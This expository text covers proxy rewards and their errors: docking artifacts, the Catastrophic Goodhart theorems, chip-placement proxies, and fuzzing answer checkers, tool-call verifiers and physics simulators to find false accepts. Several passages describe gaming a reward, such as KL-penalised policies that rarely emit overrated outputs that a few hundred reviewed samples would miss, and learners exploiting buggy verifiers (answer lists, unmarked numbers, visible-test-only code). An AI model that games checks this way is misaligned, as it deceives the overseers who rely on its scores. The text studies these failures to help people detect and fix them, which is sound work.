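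The paper gives no count of artifacts at this scale, but the team reports that, in its experience, they start to appear in the top one in a million molecules. The team set a less strict threshold, at about the top one in 250,000, which admitted 50,165 molecules. About 13,000 of these were in the top one in a million, where the team would expect artifacts.

The design also kept out many potential artifacts. AmpC binds almost exclusively to negatively charged molecules, so the team docked only the 360 million negatively charged molecules in the library and deliberately gave the rest a bad score. In an earlier screen against AmpC, more than 96 percent of the 727 molecules in the top-scoring group were negatively charged, and most of the others were artifacts. After docking the 360 million molecules, the team removed those whose polar atoms had no suitable partner in the protein, and inspected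 the remaining candidates by eye before choosing which to make.

Of the 241 molecules that the supplier synthesised and the team tested, 106 (44 percent) inhibited the enzyme by a generous cutoff. Only 24 had an estimated inhibition constant below 10 micromolar (lower means more potent). Mailhot and colleagues did not sort the 135 failures into artifacts and ordinary mistakes. Their result shows that a team can get good molecules out of a library this large if it filters carefully and does not rely on the very top of the ranking, but not what an unfiltered top 100 would have contained.

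Docking larger libraries has so far remained worthwhile. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) compared a screen of 1.7 billion molecules against β-lactamase with an earlier one of 99 million, and reported that the larger screen had twice the hit rate and more potent inhibitors. Mailhot and colleagues then compared 187 of their molecules with the 187 best-scoring ones tested from the 1.7-billion screen. Their set included 27 inhibitors more potent than 13 micromolar, and the set from the 1.7-billion screen included 11. Much of this evidence comes from overlapping groups of researchers who use the same docking program, and other scoring functions may make more or fewer errors.

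### Noise and holes

Larger libraries can produce both better hits and more artifacts because docking makes two kinds of error. Ordinary noise affects every molecule, since the score is an approximation that comes out somewhat too high for some molecules and too low for others. A hole is a specific flaw, such as a missing energy penalty, that affects few molecules but raises their scores enormously. The 2023 researchers noted that molecules overrated because of noise are spread fairly evenly through the ranking, while those overrated because of holes are concentrated at the top. Rank spreading therefore helps only with holes.

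Noise makes the top of a list disappointing, but it does not make it useless. Write the engineered reward as

> R' = R + η

where η is the error, and suppose that R and η are independent and normally distributed around zero. The average true value of configurations with score u is then

> u · σ_R² / (σ_R² + σ_η²)

where σ_R and σ_η are the standard deviations of the true value and the error. If the error has twice the standard deviation of the true value, a score of 10 corresponds to a true value of 2 on average, and a score of 20 to a true value of 4. The score exaggerates fivefold, but choosing a higher one still pays.

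*A quantitative model of structure-based virtual screening performance* tested a similar model on docking, using data from three campaigns in which chemists had made and tested 2,544 molecules with poor, middling and excellent scores. The model treated the score as a noisy, normally distributed predictor of binding strength and reproduced the measured hit rates well. But noise alone does not explain why hit rates often level off and then fall at the very best scores, so the model needed a separate term for artifacts.

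### When more optimisation stops helping

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out how the distribution of errors determines whether stronger selection keeps improving the true objective. The answer depends on the distribution's tail, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if

> e^(sz) · P(η > z) → ∞ as z → ∞, for every s > 0

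An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above z shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as z grows. Power laws and lognormal distributions are heavy-tailed, and the normal distribution is light-tailed.

They modelled optimisation as keeping only configurations whose score exceeds a threshold t, then raising t. Suppose that the true value and the error are independent, that the error's tail is heavy (in a slightly stricter sense than the one above), and that the true value has a finite average and a sufficiently lighter tail than the error. Then

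> E[R | R' ≥ t] → E[R] as t → ∞

where E is the average. The configurations with the very highest scores are then no better on average than configurations chosen at random. This is the outcome that the authors call catastrophic Goodhart.

The opposite happens if the error is independent of the true value and its tail is light enough that

> P(η > z + 1) / P(η > z) → 0 as z → ∞

In that case, as long as the true value has a finite average and no upper limit, the average true value of the selected configurations grows without bound. (An exponential tail falls between the two results, because its ratio is a constant.)

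This ratio gives the intuition behind both theorems. To reach a higher threshold, a configuration needs either more true value or more error. Under a normal distribution, each additional unit of error is much less likely than the last, so high scores increasingly require true value as well. Under a power law, the ratio approaches 1, so an error slightly larger than an already huge one is almost as likely, and the highest scores come from error alone.

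Suppose the true value follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the error follows the same distribution, configurations scoring above 3 have an average true value of about 1.8, and those scoring above 10 average 5.1. Now suppose the error is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number z with probability 1/z³. The average true value is then about 1.3 for configurations scoring above 3, but only 0.3 for those above 10 and 0.03 for those above 100. A designer who checked only configurations with moderately high scores would conclude that the reward worked.

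The scores of a finite set of molecules cannot strictly be heavy-tailed, because some molecule has the largest error. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation for language models, and count a distribution as heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve fits it well. Even this may be stricter than necessary. In the docking simulation, the artifact distribution was uniform and had a hard upper limit, but artifacts still took over the top of the ranking because so many of their scores lay beyond those of ordinary molecules. The result of a search of limited size depends on whether errors or true quality account for most of the scores that the search can reach.

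### Rare errors in a trained model

A similar result applies to a common safeguard in training language models, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward when the model's behaviour moves away from that of the original model. The penalty is usually the KL divergence, which measures how much the model's output probabilities have changed. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the original model, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small penalty. If the heavy tail comes from errors and the true value is light-tailed, these policies can be no better than the original model.

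Such a policy slightly raises the probability of outputs that score above some very high threshold t, to c/t, and otherwise behaves almost normally. This adds roughly c to the average reward. With c = 10 and t = 100,000, the policy produces a greatly overrated output once in 10,000 attempts, and someone who reads a few hundred samples will probably see nothing wrong. The proof shows that these policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues say that whether training finds one depends on how the training proceeds.

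### Errors that depend on quality

The reassuring theorem for light tails requires errors to be independent of true value, which Kwa and colleagues think is often false in practice. In their counterexample, the true value is again normal with standard deviation 1. The score is exactly right except when the true value lies between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. All the errors are therefore light-tailed and average zero. To score 10 without error, a configuration needs a true value ten standard deviations above the mean. A mediocre configuration with a true value near 1 needs an error of only about 9, or 4.5 standard deviations, which is far more likely. The highest scores therefore go almost entirely to mediocre configurations. The paper gives the limit of their average true value as 0, but it should be 1, because configurations with true values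 near 1 need the smallest errors to reach a high score. With either limit, selecting for still higher scores eventually stops improving the average true value.

Dependence between a reward's errors and true quality may also explain why optimisation can fail when the reward's tail looks light. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are trained rather than written by hand. They used both to score 30,000 strings of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and the larger one to score 16,000 passages generated by a language model. Most results looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Yet Gao, Schulman and Hilton had earlier found that optimising against reward models eventually lowers true performance. Kwa and colleagues suggest that outputs with large errors also tend to have features that people dislike.

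Random samples contain few extreme scores, so the researchers also ran an optimiser that changed tokens to raise the larger model's score. Its best string scored 2.24, compared with about 0.33 for the language model's ordinary output, but the language model was so unlikely to produce this string that it offered no easy way to raise the average reward. The researchers could not rule out a heavy tail in the scores, because the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible strings.

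## The expensive evaluator that settles each case

A high score on a strange-looking configuration suggests that the reward is wrong but doesn't prove it. The researchers who inspected the top of the sigma-2 ranking had good chemical reasons to call those molecules artifacts, but they would have needed laboratory tests to show that a particular one fails to bind. Any search for disagreements needs an evaluator more trustworthy than the engineered reward, which is usually too expensive to run on every configuration.

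### What can serve as ground truth

The strongest evaluator is an exact solver, a program that finds the best answer to a problem and proves that no better one exists. If a quick rule packs some parcels into five vans, a solver can show that four would be enough. Solving time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, so solvers are most useful on small cases. The proof also covers only the problem as written. If the formulation omits the vans' weight limit, the four-van answer may be unusable.

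An evaluator can check a computer program by running it and a reference solution on the same inputs and comparing the results, often within seconds or minutes. This comparison misses any error that the chosen inputs do not trigger, and a bug in the reference can make a wrong program look right. The comparison can also reject a correct program when a task has several right answers, such as two equally short routes.

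A physical experiment measures the outcome directly, but each case takes materials and labor, and experiments produce their own artifacts. For example, some molecules clump together in solution, and the clumps disable an enzyme even though no molecule fits its pocket.

A higher-fidelity model is a slower simulation that leaves out less. One example in drug discovery is free energy perturbation, which simulates a molecule gradually disappearing from the protein's pocket and from plain water, and uses the difference in energy to estimate how strongly the molecule binds. *Molecular docking and dynamics in protein serine/threonine kinase drug discovery* reports that such refinements take several orders of magnitude more computing than docking. Their predictions still depend heavily on the force field, the set of formulas that approximates the forces between atoms.

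Human judgment can cover qualities that nobody has managed to write down, but it is slow and people disagree. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives a measure of the disagreement. METR asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 patches by AI models from mid-2024 to late 2025. Most of the patches had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, without being told which patches were which. They accepted only 68 percent of the human patches.

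METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34 percent would become 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some of these rejections were for poor style, so a designer who only wants working code would count fewer false accepts than one who wants code that a project would merge.

The weakest evaluator is a second proxy, another approximate score that takes few resources to run and may be wrong as often as the first. When the two proxies disagree about a configuration, at least one must be wrong, but the disagreement does not show which.

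This order is only a rule of thumb, because a careful expert's judgment is better than an exact solution to the wrong problem.

### Screening in two stages

Disagreement between proxies is still a good way to choose which configurations to test with the expensive evaluator. The designer first scores every configuration with the engineered reward and keeps those at the top. A check of moderate cost, with different weaknesses, then flags the ones it rates much lower. The expensive evaluator tests the flagged configurations along with a control group of unflagged ones that scored about as well on the engineered reward.

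Without the control group, a designer can't tell whether the filter's flags predict failure. Most top-ranked molecules may fail in the laboratory anyway, in which case a filter that flagged them at random would look accurate. The control group also shows how many bad configurations the filter missed. METR ran a similar check for false rejects by having maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests. The maintainers found valid patches for only 1 of the 27 issues those patches addressed.

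*Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) applied the two-stage design to docking. The researchers began with an earlier screen of 1.71 billion molecules against AmpC, the bacterial enzyme from the previous section. Chemists had already made and tested more than 1,400 of the high scorers. The researchers rescored those molecules with FACTS, which treats the surrounding water as a continuous medium when estimating binding energy. According to *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024), an article on the drug-discovery blog Practical Fragments, most true inhibitors fell into one cluster when the researchers plotted one score against the other, and 262 of the 268 molecules outside it showed no activity even at 200 micromolar.

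That is 98 percent, but most of the molecules would have been inactive even if picked at random. In *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, only 247 of 1,293 high-ranking AmpC molecules were true inhibitors, so a random 268 would include about 217 inactive ones, or 81 percent. FACTS did better than chance, but by less than the 98 percent suggests.

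The team also rescored the top 165,000 to 500,000 molecules from screens against other targets and flagged 7 to 19 percent of the original hits as likely artifacts. Based on existing laboratory results, the filter would have discarded no strong binders for six of the targets and one for each of the other three.

A prospective test provided better evidence. The researchers chose 128 very high-scoring AmpC molecules that nobody had tested, some flagged and some not, and tested them all.

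| Group | Tested | Active at 200 micromolar | Inactive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 39 | 0 | 39 |
| Not flagged | 89 | 51 | 38 |

If the flags were unrelated to activity, the chance of all 39 flagged molecules being inactive would be less than one in a billion. This doesn't show that flagged molecules are never active, since 39 tests could plausibly find no active molecules even if the true rate were as high as 7 percent. The filter also missed 38 of the 77 inactive molecules. Some of those may be ordinary overestimates, too small to stand out when the two scores are compared.

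The verdicts also depend on the cutoff. Only 19 of the 51 active molecules had an inhibition constant below 50 micromolar. To check the assay, the researchers tested the ten most potent inhibitors for clumping, and one formed detectable clumps.

The same team tried two other rescoring methods, both of which take more computing than FACTS. GBMV, another method that treats water as a continuous medium, found at most 24 artifacts and wrongly flagged 9 true binders. Absolute binding free energy perturbation (AB-FEP) found 37 artifacts and flagged no true binders. These counts probably refer to the molecules that FACTS had already sorted, which would favour FACTS in the comparison. Even so, GBMV's nine false alarms show that a check that takes more computing can be worse.

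AB-FEP also did well in *Shape-Based Virtual Screening of a Billion-Compound Library Identifies Mycobacterial Lipoamide Dehydrogenase Inhibitors*. The researchers had tested 88 molecules and confirmed six as hits. Neither of two less computationally demanding scores could separate the six from the rest, but AB-FEP ranked all of them in its top 12. The researchers ran AB-FEP after they had the laboratory results, so this is weaker evidence than a prospective test.

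### Why the second check must make different mistakes

For pass-or-fail checks, the important figure is how often the second check rejects wrong outputs that the first accepted. A second test suite that rejects 99 percent of wrong programs adds nothing if the remaining 1 percent are the same ones the first suite accepts.

A similar argument applies to graded scores. Let the engineered reward be R' = R + η, as before, and let the second check be Q = R + ζ. Suppose the errors η and ζ are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and have correlation ρ. The true value cancels in the difference R' − Q, which leaves η − ζ. For a configuration that the reward overrates by e, this difference averages (1 − ρ)e. Across all configurations, its standard deviation is √(2(1 − ρ)). The overrated configuration therefore stands out by an average of

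> e · √((1 − ρ)/2)

standard deviations. If e = 5, this is 3.5 when the errors are independent and 1.1 when their correlation is 0.9. If the errors are identical, the two scores never differ and the check is useless. The rare holes in a real reward don't follow a normal distribution, but a second check with the same hole will miss them for the same reason.

Kim, Correy and colleagues (2025), in *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes*, compared predictions of a molecule's position in a protein with X-ray structures and measured how much different programs' errors overlap. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 are neural networks trained on known structures, while DOCK uses formulas from physics. AlphaFold 3's errors had a correlation of 0.72 with Chai-1's and 0.45 with DOCK's. Chai-1 placed about 70 percent of molecules correctly, compared with 41 percent for DOCK,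 but it was more likely to go wrong on the same molecules as AlphaFold 3. A designer looking for AlphaFold 3's mistakes might therefore learn more from DOCK than from Chai-1.

A useful filter needs to be accurate as well as independent, because even a coin toss makes independent errors. On the 1,293 AmpC molecules, the chance that a score ranked a random inhibitor above a random inactive molecule was about 77 percent for docking, 68 percent for Boltz-2 (a neural network that predicts binding strength) and 61 percent for AlphaFold 3's confidence, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. AlphaFold 3's confidence would therefore be a poor filter for this enzyme even if its errors were independent of docking's.

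Two methods can also share an error through their inputs. Rescoring often starts from the molecule's docked position, which *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* lists among the things that can shift the result. A wrong tautomer is harder to catch, because if the library file contains it, a second program will score the same wrong form and may well give it a good score.

Averaging the two scores discards much of the information. If one score is 10 too high and the other is right, the average is 5 too high and no longer shows that the two disagreed. Martis and Téletchéa (2025), in *Ten quick tips to perform meaningful and reproducible molecular docking calculations*, note that weighted sums of several docking scores in theory combine their strengths but in practice often have new limitations. They also compare rankings from different programs rather than raw scores.

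### Proxies in chip placement

A computer chip contains large blocks called macros, such as memories, and often hundreds of thousands of small standard cells. Designers place the macros early. Software then places the cells, distributes the clock signal and routes the wires. It can't estimate the chip's speed and power with much confidence until those steps are done. *PPAPlace* (Chen and Han, 2026) reports that this full flow takes an average of 3.7 hours per placement.

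Most placement programs therefore minimise an estimate of wirelength that takes less than a minute to compute. For each net, a set of pins that wires must connect, the estimate adds the width and height of the smallest rectangle around the pins:

> HPWL = sum over all nets of (max x − min x + max y − min y)

A common version of half-perimeter wirelength (HPWL) counts only the pins on macros and fixed terminals. *EGGPlacer* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this version ignores the connections and space that the standard cells need.

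In *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024) ran six placement methods through the full flow on ChiPBench, a benchmark of 20 circuits. Their main timing measure was slack, the time a signal has to spare, which is negative if the signal arrives late. The table gives each result relative to the default placer in OpenROAD, an open-source chip-design program. Lower is better in every column.

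| Method | Macro-only HPWL | Routed wirelength | Worst lateness | Total lateness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WireMask-EA | 0.647 | 1.099 | 1.085 | 0.995 |
| ChiPFormer | 0.681 | 1.024 | 1.031 | 1.355 |
| AutoDMP | 0.698 | 0.950 | 1.196 | 1.540 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.836 | 1.097 | 1.121 | 1.311 |
| DREAMPlace | 0.857 | 1.059 | 1.112 | 1.025 |
| MaskPlace | 1.681 | 1.148 | 1.014 | 0.978 |

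MaskPlace had by far the worst macro-only HPWL of the six, but the best timing. On one processor design, its macro-only HPWL was more than five times that of AutoDMP, while its total lateness was about an eighth of AutoDMP's. HPWL that included the standard cells tracked routed wirelength closely, but routed wirelength was only weakly related to timing, so the fuller estimate is still a poor proxy for the chip's speed.

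*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) examined a more elaborate proxy from Google's AlphaChip, which adds penalties for density and congestion to the wirelength. On a 45-nanometre version of a processor called BlackParrot, simulated annealing had the lowest proxy cost of six placements and a human expert's placement had the highest. After routing, simulated annealing had the worst total lateness of the six, at 3,013 nanoseconds, and the human had the best, at 322. In a 7-nanometre version, the gap was much smaller, at 425 against 357.

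The researchers also compared the order of 30 AlphaChip placements of another design, all with low proxy costs, under the proxy and after routing. The proxy ordered about 53 percent of pairs correctly for worst lateness and 70 percent for routed wirelength. Restricting the sample to low costs tends to weaken any correlation, but an optimiser has to choose within this range.

Chen and Han looked for a check between these two extremes of compute. They made 20 placements for each of ten circuits and compared timing estimates from several stages with the final result.

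| Stage | Average time (hours) | Rank correlation with final worst slack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HPWL | under 0.01 | −0.03 |
| Timing estimate before clock wiring | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| After clock wiring | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| After global routing | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| Full flow | 3.7 | 1 (by definition) |

Global routing plans the approximate path of each wire. The correlation after this stage was at least 0.78 on every circuit, but after clock wiring it ranged from −0.31 to 0.83. With 100 hours of computing, a designer could run the full flow on 27 placements, or take 200 placements through global routing in 40 hours and use the other 60 for full runs on 16 of them, divided between suspects and controls.

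The placements in this comparison came from varying one placer's settings, so the correlation might weaken if a program optimised the global-routing estimate directly. But Chen and Han trained a neural network on such estimates and used it to guide placement. This improved average timing on five other circuits, so the estimate seems to withstand some optimisation. *DiversePlace* (2026) instead keeps several good but dissimilar layouts from the fast early stage and uses later evaluation to choose among them.

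### Who checks the evaluator?

Calling an evaluator ground truth may seem only to move the problem of error from the reward to the evaluator. The full chip flow is software that predicts how an unbuilt chip will behave. *See it to Place it* (2026) argues that the flow's results also mix the quality of the macro placement with the effects of later design choices. Chance can affect the results as well. In *An Updated Assessment*, ten runs of simulated annealing that differed only in their random seeds had proxy costs between 0.912 and 0.943, but their total lateness ranged from 37 to 141 nanoseconds. If chip flows, assays and maintainers can all be wrong, a sceptic can ask for a second evaluator to check the first, and then a third to check the second.

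A test of the reward can do without a perfect judge as long as the judge's errors are independent of the reward's. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts a fraction a of bad configurations and wrongly rejects a fraction b of good ones. In a group where a share p is bad, it rejects b + p(1 − a − b). If the bad share is p₁ among flagged configurations and p₂ in the control group, the rejection rates differ by

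> (p₁ − p₂)(1 − a − b)

As long as a + b is below 1, the judge's errors shrink the expected difference but cannot create or reverse one. METR's maintainers rejected 32 percent of the merged human patches, so b = 0.32 if all of those patches were good. If the maintainers also never accepted a bad patch (a = 0), a true difference of 50 percentage points would show up as 34, and METR would need more reviews to detect it reliably.

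The formula assumes that a and b are the same in both groups. That assumption fails if the judge has the same flaw as the reward. For example, a rescoring program that leaves out the same energy penalty as DOCK will accept many of the molecules that DOCK overrates, and the difference between the groups can disappear.

Group averages also cannot settle an individual case. For that, the designer can repeat the measurement or test for a known weakness of the expensive evaluator, as the AmpC researchers did when they looked for clumping. An error shared by every available evaluator will still go unnoticed. Chen and Han used the same circuit description and flow settings at every stage, so a mistake in either could skew both the early and final estimates, and the two could agree closely while overstating the chip's speed.

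## Fuzzing checkers and simulators

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and recording those that make it fail. Ordinary software often fails by crashing, which is easy to detect. A faulty reward usually returns a normal-looking score, so fuzzing one also requires a quick way to tell that the score is wrong. A laboratory assay or a panel of human reviewers is too slow to judge thousands of inputs an hour.

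### The fuzzing loop

A fuzzer starts from a pool of seed inputs, ordinary examples such as correct answers to a few test questions. It picks one, makes a small random change (a mutation) and runs the program on the result. A check called an oracle then tests whether the output breaks a stated expectation, and if it does, the fuzzer records the input. The fuzzer also returns promising inputs to the pool for later mutations to build on, and repeats the cycle until its budget runs out.

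Fuzzers differ mainly in how they identify promising inputs, which depends on what they can observe. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of software testing in robotics, distinguishes black-box, grey-box and white-box fuzzing by how much the tester knows about the program's internals. With some access to those internals, a fuzzer can measure code coverage, the share of the program's code that its inputs have run, and keep any input that reaches new code, even if that input causes no failure. Without access, it can still use the program's outputs, for example by keeping the highest-scoring inputs when it attacks a graded reward.

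### Two quick oracles

Differential testing gives the same input to two programs that should agree and looks for conflicts. For a verifier, the usual pair is a permissive checker and a strict one. Any output that the permissive checker accepts and the strict one rejects is a candidate false accept, and only these candidates need further checking.

Metamorphic testing needs only one program. Chen and colleagues proposed it in 1998, according to *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026). The tester states how the outputs for two related inputs should be related, without having to know the correct output for either. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) gives the example of a program that computes factorials. If it returns r for n, it should return r · (n + 1) for n + 1. A tester who doesn't know 20! can still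 check that the program's answer for 21 is 21 times its answer for 20.

Two relations are useful for testing an answer checker. Rewording a correct answer without changing its meaning should not change the verdict, and changing its meaning should make the checker reject an answer it had accepted.

Suppose the question is 17 + 25. A lenient checker accepts any output that contains the number 42. A strict checker looks for the words "Final answer:" and reads the first number after them. The fuzzer starts from the first output in the table and produces the other three by mutation.

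| Output | Lenient checker | Strict checker | Ground truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final answer: 42 | Accepts | Accepts | Right |
| 17 + 25 = 42 | Accepts | Rejects | Right |
| It might be 42. Final answer: 52 | Accepts | Rejects | Wrong |
| Final answer: 42 or 52 | Accepts | Accepts | Wrong |

Differential testing flags the second and third outputs. The third is a real false accept, but the strict checker was wrong to reject the second unless the task required the marker. Both checkers wrongly accept the fourth output, so comparing them misses the error. A metamorphic test catches it, because adding a conflicting answer to a correct one should have changed the verdict and didn't.

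The fuzzer returns the third output to the pool and adds more numbers to it. After enough rounds, it may produce a list of every whole number from 1 to 100 followed by a meaningless final answer. The lenient checker accepts this output for every question whose answer is on the list. A model in training could use the list without doing any arithmetic, so this flaw is much more serious than the one the fuzzer started from.

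### A metamorphic audit of real answer checkers

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) applied both relations to four existing mathematics checkers. Two were the math-verify library with different settings. The third tidied up the text of an answer and compared it with the reference. The fourth, a cascade, tried an exact text match, then a numerical comparison, then an algebraic one. Xin altered 4,990 reference answers with 43 kinds of change and collected 307,420 verdicts.

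The checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the rewrites that preserved an answer's meaning. For math-verify's default setting, 93 percent of the failures came from spaces and punctuation. Both of its settings accepted ½ in standard mathematical notation and rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop.

Those are all false rejects. To look for false accepts, Xin changed reference answers by 1 in either direction. Three checkers rejected every altered answer, but the cascade accepted all of them when the reference was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. It tolerated a relative error of one part in 10,000, so 10,001 passed for 10,000. With a reference of 1,000,000, the same rule would accept anything within 100 of the right answer. The cascade's overall false-accept rate on this test was 16 percent because 206 of the 1,287 references were 10,000 or more. On a training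 set of large integers, the rate would be near 100 percent.

Xin also counted checker crashes and timeouts separately. The cascade returned no verdict on 12.7 percent of the harmless rewrites. Without a separate count, a checker that crashed on every wrong answer would appear to reject them all.

### Planted bugs in three verifiers

Ray used differential testing on three kinds of verifier, writing a buggy and a strict version of each. The first checked answers to simple arithmetic questions. The second checked tool calls, which are requests from a language model to another program to do something, such as send an email. The model writes them in JSON, a text format made of named fields. The third checked short Python functions, such as one that reverses a string. The bugs were mistakes a hurried programmer could plausibly make.

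| Verifier | Planted bugs | Wrong outputs per run | False-accept rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Math answers | Accepts the first number found anywhere; needs no final-answer marker; ignores contradictory answers; allows too large a numerical error | 120 | 83% |
| JSON tool calls | Checks only that required fields exist; ignores extra fields; silently drops duplicate fields; picks a request out of surrounding text | 500 | 87% |
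| Python code | Runs only the tests the model can see; accepts the expected result as printed text; has no time limit | 100 | 56% |

The rates are averages over ten runs with different random seeds. Ray designed each mutation to produce an output known to be right or wrong, so the false-accept rates do not depend on trusting the strict verifiers. The strict versions accepted none of the wrong outputs, though Ray limits this result to the cases generated.

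The high rates are weak evidence of how often real verifiers fail, because Ray planted the bugs and then chose mutations to trigger them. Real mathematics checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* cites one that rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers on a standard set of problems and accepted no wrong ones. Test suites for code do tend to accept wrong programs, so Ray's third verifier is closer to practice.

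Ray also ran some of the outputs through existing open-source tools. Math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong outputs, all from a single mutation that puts the right value in a sentence without marking it as the final answer. Ray describes this as a mismatch with his stricter rules, and it is a bug only if the task asks for a marked answer. A checker built on the algebra library SymPy accepted none of the 60 and still passed all 40 correct answers, but it could read only 76 of the 100 outputs, compared with 90 for math-verify. The tool-call checker jsonschema accepted none of 80 bad requests, but it had failed to read any of them, so the test can't establish whether it would accept a well-formed request to the wrong address.

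The buggy and strict verifiers differed most clearly in a small test on programming tasks in the style of HumanEval, a common coding benchmark. The buggy verifier accepted all 16 incorrect programs, the strict one accepted none, and both accepted the four correct ones.

### How quickly a search finds the bugs

Ray next reworded the mutations to see whether the false accepts depended on exact phrasing. False accepts, which the buggy verifier accepted and the strict one rejected, made up 51 percent of the reworded math outputs, 89 percent of the tool calls and 53 percent of the programs. The fuzzer then kept only those outputs and mutated them again, and the rate rose to 100 percent for all three. Some of that increase was inevitable because of the selection. But every new mutation also produced a false accept, which means that the errors cover whole families of outputs.

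A separate experiment limited how many times an attacker could query the verifier. The attacker drew from a fixed pool of output templates and found a false accept within two queries in 94 of 100 trials for math and 98 of 100 for tool calls. It found one within four queries in every trial. It needed so few queries mostly because false accepts were common in the pool. Two random draws find a false accept 75 percent of the time if half the templates are false accepts, but only about 0.2 percent of the time if one in a thousand is.

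Ray also trained a simple tabular learner on each verifier's reward. The learner's whole policy was a table of templates, with one adjustable number for each that set how often the learner chose it. In each round, the learner sampled a batch of templates, received the verifier's reward and made the rewarded templates more likely.

| Verifier used in training | Average reward | Share passing the strict verifier |
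| --- | --- | --- |
| Math, buggy | 0.97 | 17% |
| Math, strict | 0.91 | 91% |
| JSON, buggy | 1.00 | 18% |
| JSON, strict | 0.92 | 92% |

The buggy verifiers gave the learner more reward for much worse work. Once the learner had found any templates that passed, the reward did not push it toward right answers. A second method repeatedly kept and mutated the highest-scoring templates, and about 15 percent of its final outputs passed the strict verifier. Both experiments gave the learner a list that already contained the exploits. A language model would have to produce them itself, and Ray did not test whether one does.

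### Which fixes removed the errors

Ray then added the missing checks one at a time and measured the false-accept rate after each.

| Verifier | At the start | After each added check, in order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Math answers | 83% | Require a final-answer marker, 23%; reject contradictions, 23%; tighten the numerical tolerance, 0% |
| JSON tool calls | 87% | Check the tool's name, 75%; check the values, 37%; reject extra fields, 25%; reject duplicates, 12%; require an exact request, 0% |
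| Python code | 55% | Ignore printed text, 26%; add hidden tests, 0%; check the function's name, 0%; add a time limit, 0% |

The order of the checks affects how much each one appears to help. Rejecting contradictions shows no benefit in the first row, probably because the marker requirement had already removed the outputs it would have caught. The time limit shows no benefit in the last row because no errors remained by then. To find out whether a check is redundant, a designer would have to remove it from the finished verifier and measure again.

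### Checking a simulator against physics

Simulator errors can also make a reward disagree with ground truth. A formula that correctly measures how far a simulated robot threw a ball can still overrate a throw that real physics would not allow. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists common simulator bugs, including movements applied twice per step and counters that carry over from one attempt to the next. It recommends running simple scripted policies before any training, such as one that acts at random, one that does nothing and one that is known to be bad. If any of them gets an impossible result, the simulator is wrong.

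In *PHYFU*, Xiao, Liu and Wang (2023) fuzzed four physics simulators: Google's Brax, NVIDIA's Warp, Stanford's Nimble and the open-source Taichi. They relied on the physical principle that two different starting states cannot lead to the same final state if the system has no friction, randomness or chaos and the outside forces are fixed. They couldn't use differential testing, because simulators legitimately use different approximations and so give different results for the same starting state.

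All four simulators can compute gradients, which measure how a small change in the starting state would change the final one. PHYFU uses them in the following steps:

1. Pick a valid starting state, apply random outside forces and simulate the final state.
2. Change the starting positions and velocities slightly and simulate again under the same forces.
3. Use the gradients to adjust the altered start, step by step, until its final state matches the original one.
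4. Report a gradient error if the final states never match, or a simulation error if they match while the starting states still differ.

For example, suppose a ball leaves a robot's hand at 2 metres per second, and the altered throw starts at 2.1. The adjustments should bring the second throw back to 2. If it settles at 2.5 instead and the final state is still the same, the simulator has given two different throws the same outcome.

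The starting states also have to be physically possible. When Xiao and colleagues set the angles of a robot arm at random, more than 70 percent of the resulting states were obviously invalid, such as those with the arm's hand sunk into a hard surface. So they started from a state they had checked manually, ran the simulator under varying forces, and used the states it passed through as seeds.

PHYFU tried 10,000 inputs in each of eight settings, which took 192 hours of computing. It found 5,932 inputs that broke one of the two rules, about 7 percent of the total. A single bug can affect thousands of inputs, so this figure doesn't count separate bugs. With the developers' help, Xiao and colleagues traced seven underlying bugs, two of which the developers had fixed by publication. Of the flagged inputs, 341 showed no recognisable error and may be false alarms caused by thresholds the researchers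 set by hand.

In Nimble, when several objects collided at once, the simulator applied each impact twice and doubled the total momentum. A reward for hitting a ball far would overrate any swing that produced such a collision. Brax checked for contact only at the end of each time step, so it mishandled objects that touched partway through. The example bugs in Taichi and Warp affected only the gradients, so they could mislead some training methods without changing any behaviour's score. Gradient errors made up much of the total number of errors. In Brax's bouncing-ball setting, for example, 669 inputs produced gradients that pointed the wrong way, and 145 produced wrong positions.

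The ban on friction is a serious limit because walking and gripping depend on friction. Someone also has to think of each law and write it down. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (2026) describes a method that discovers such relations automatically and identifies the constraint and the constant behind a fault.

### Flaws that learned agents found first

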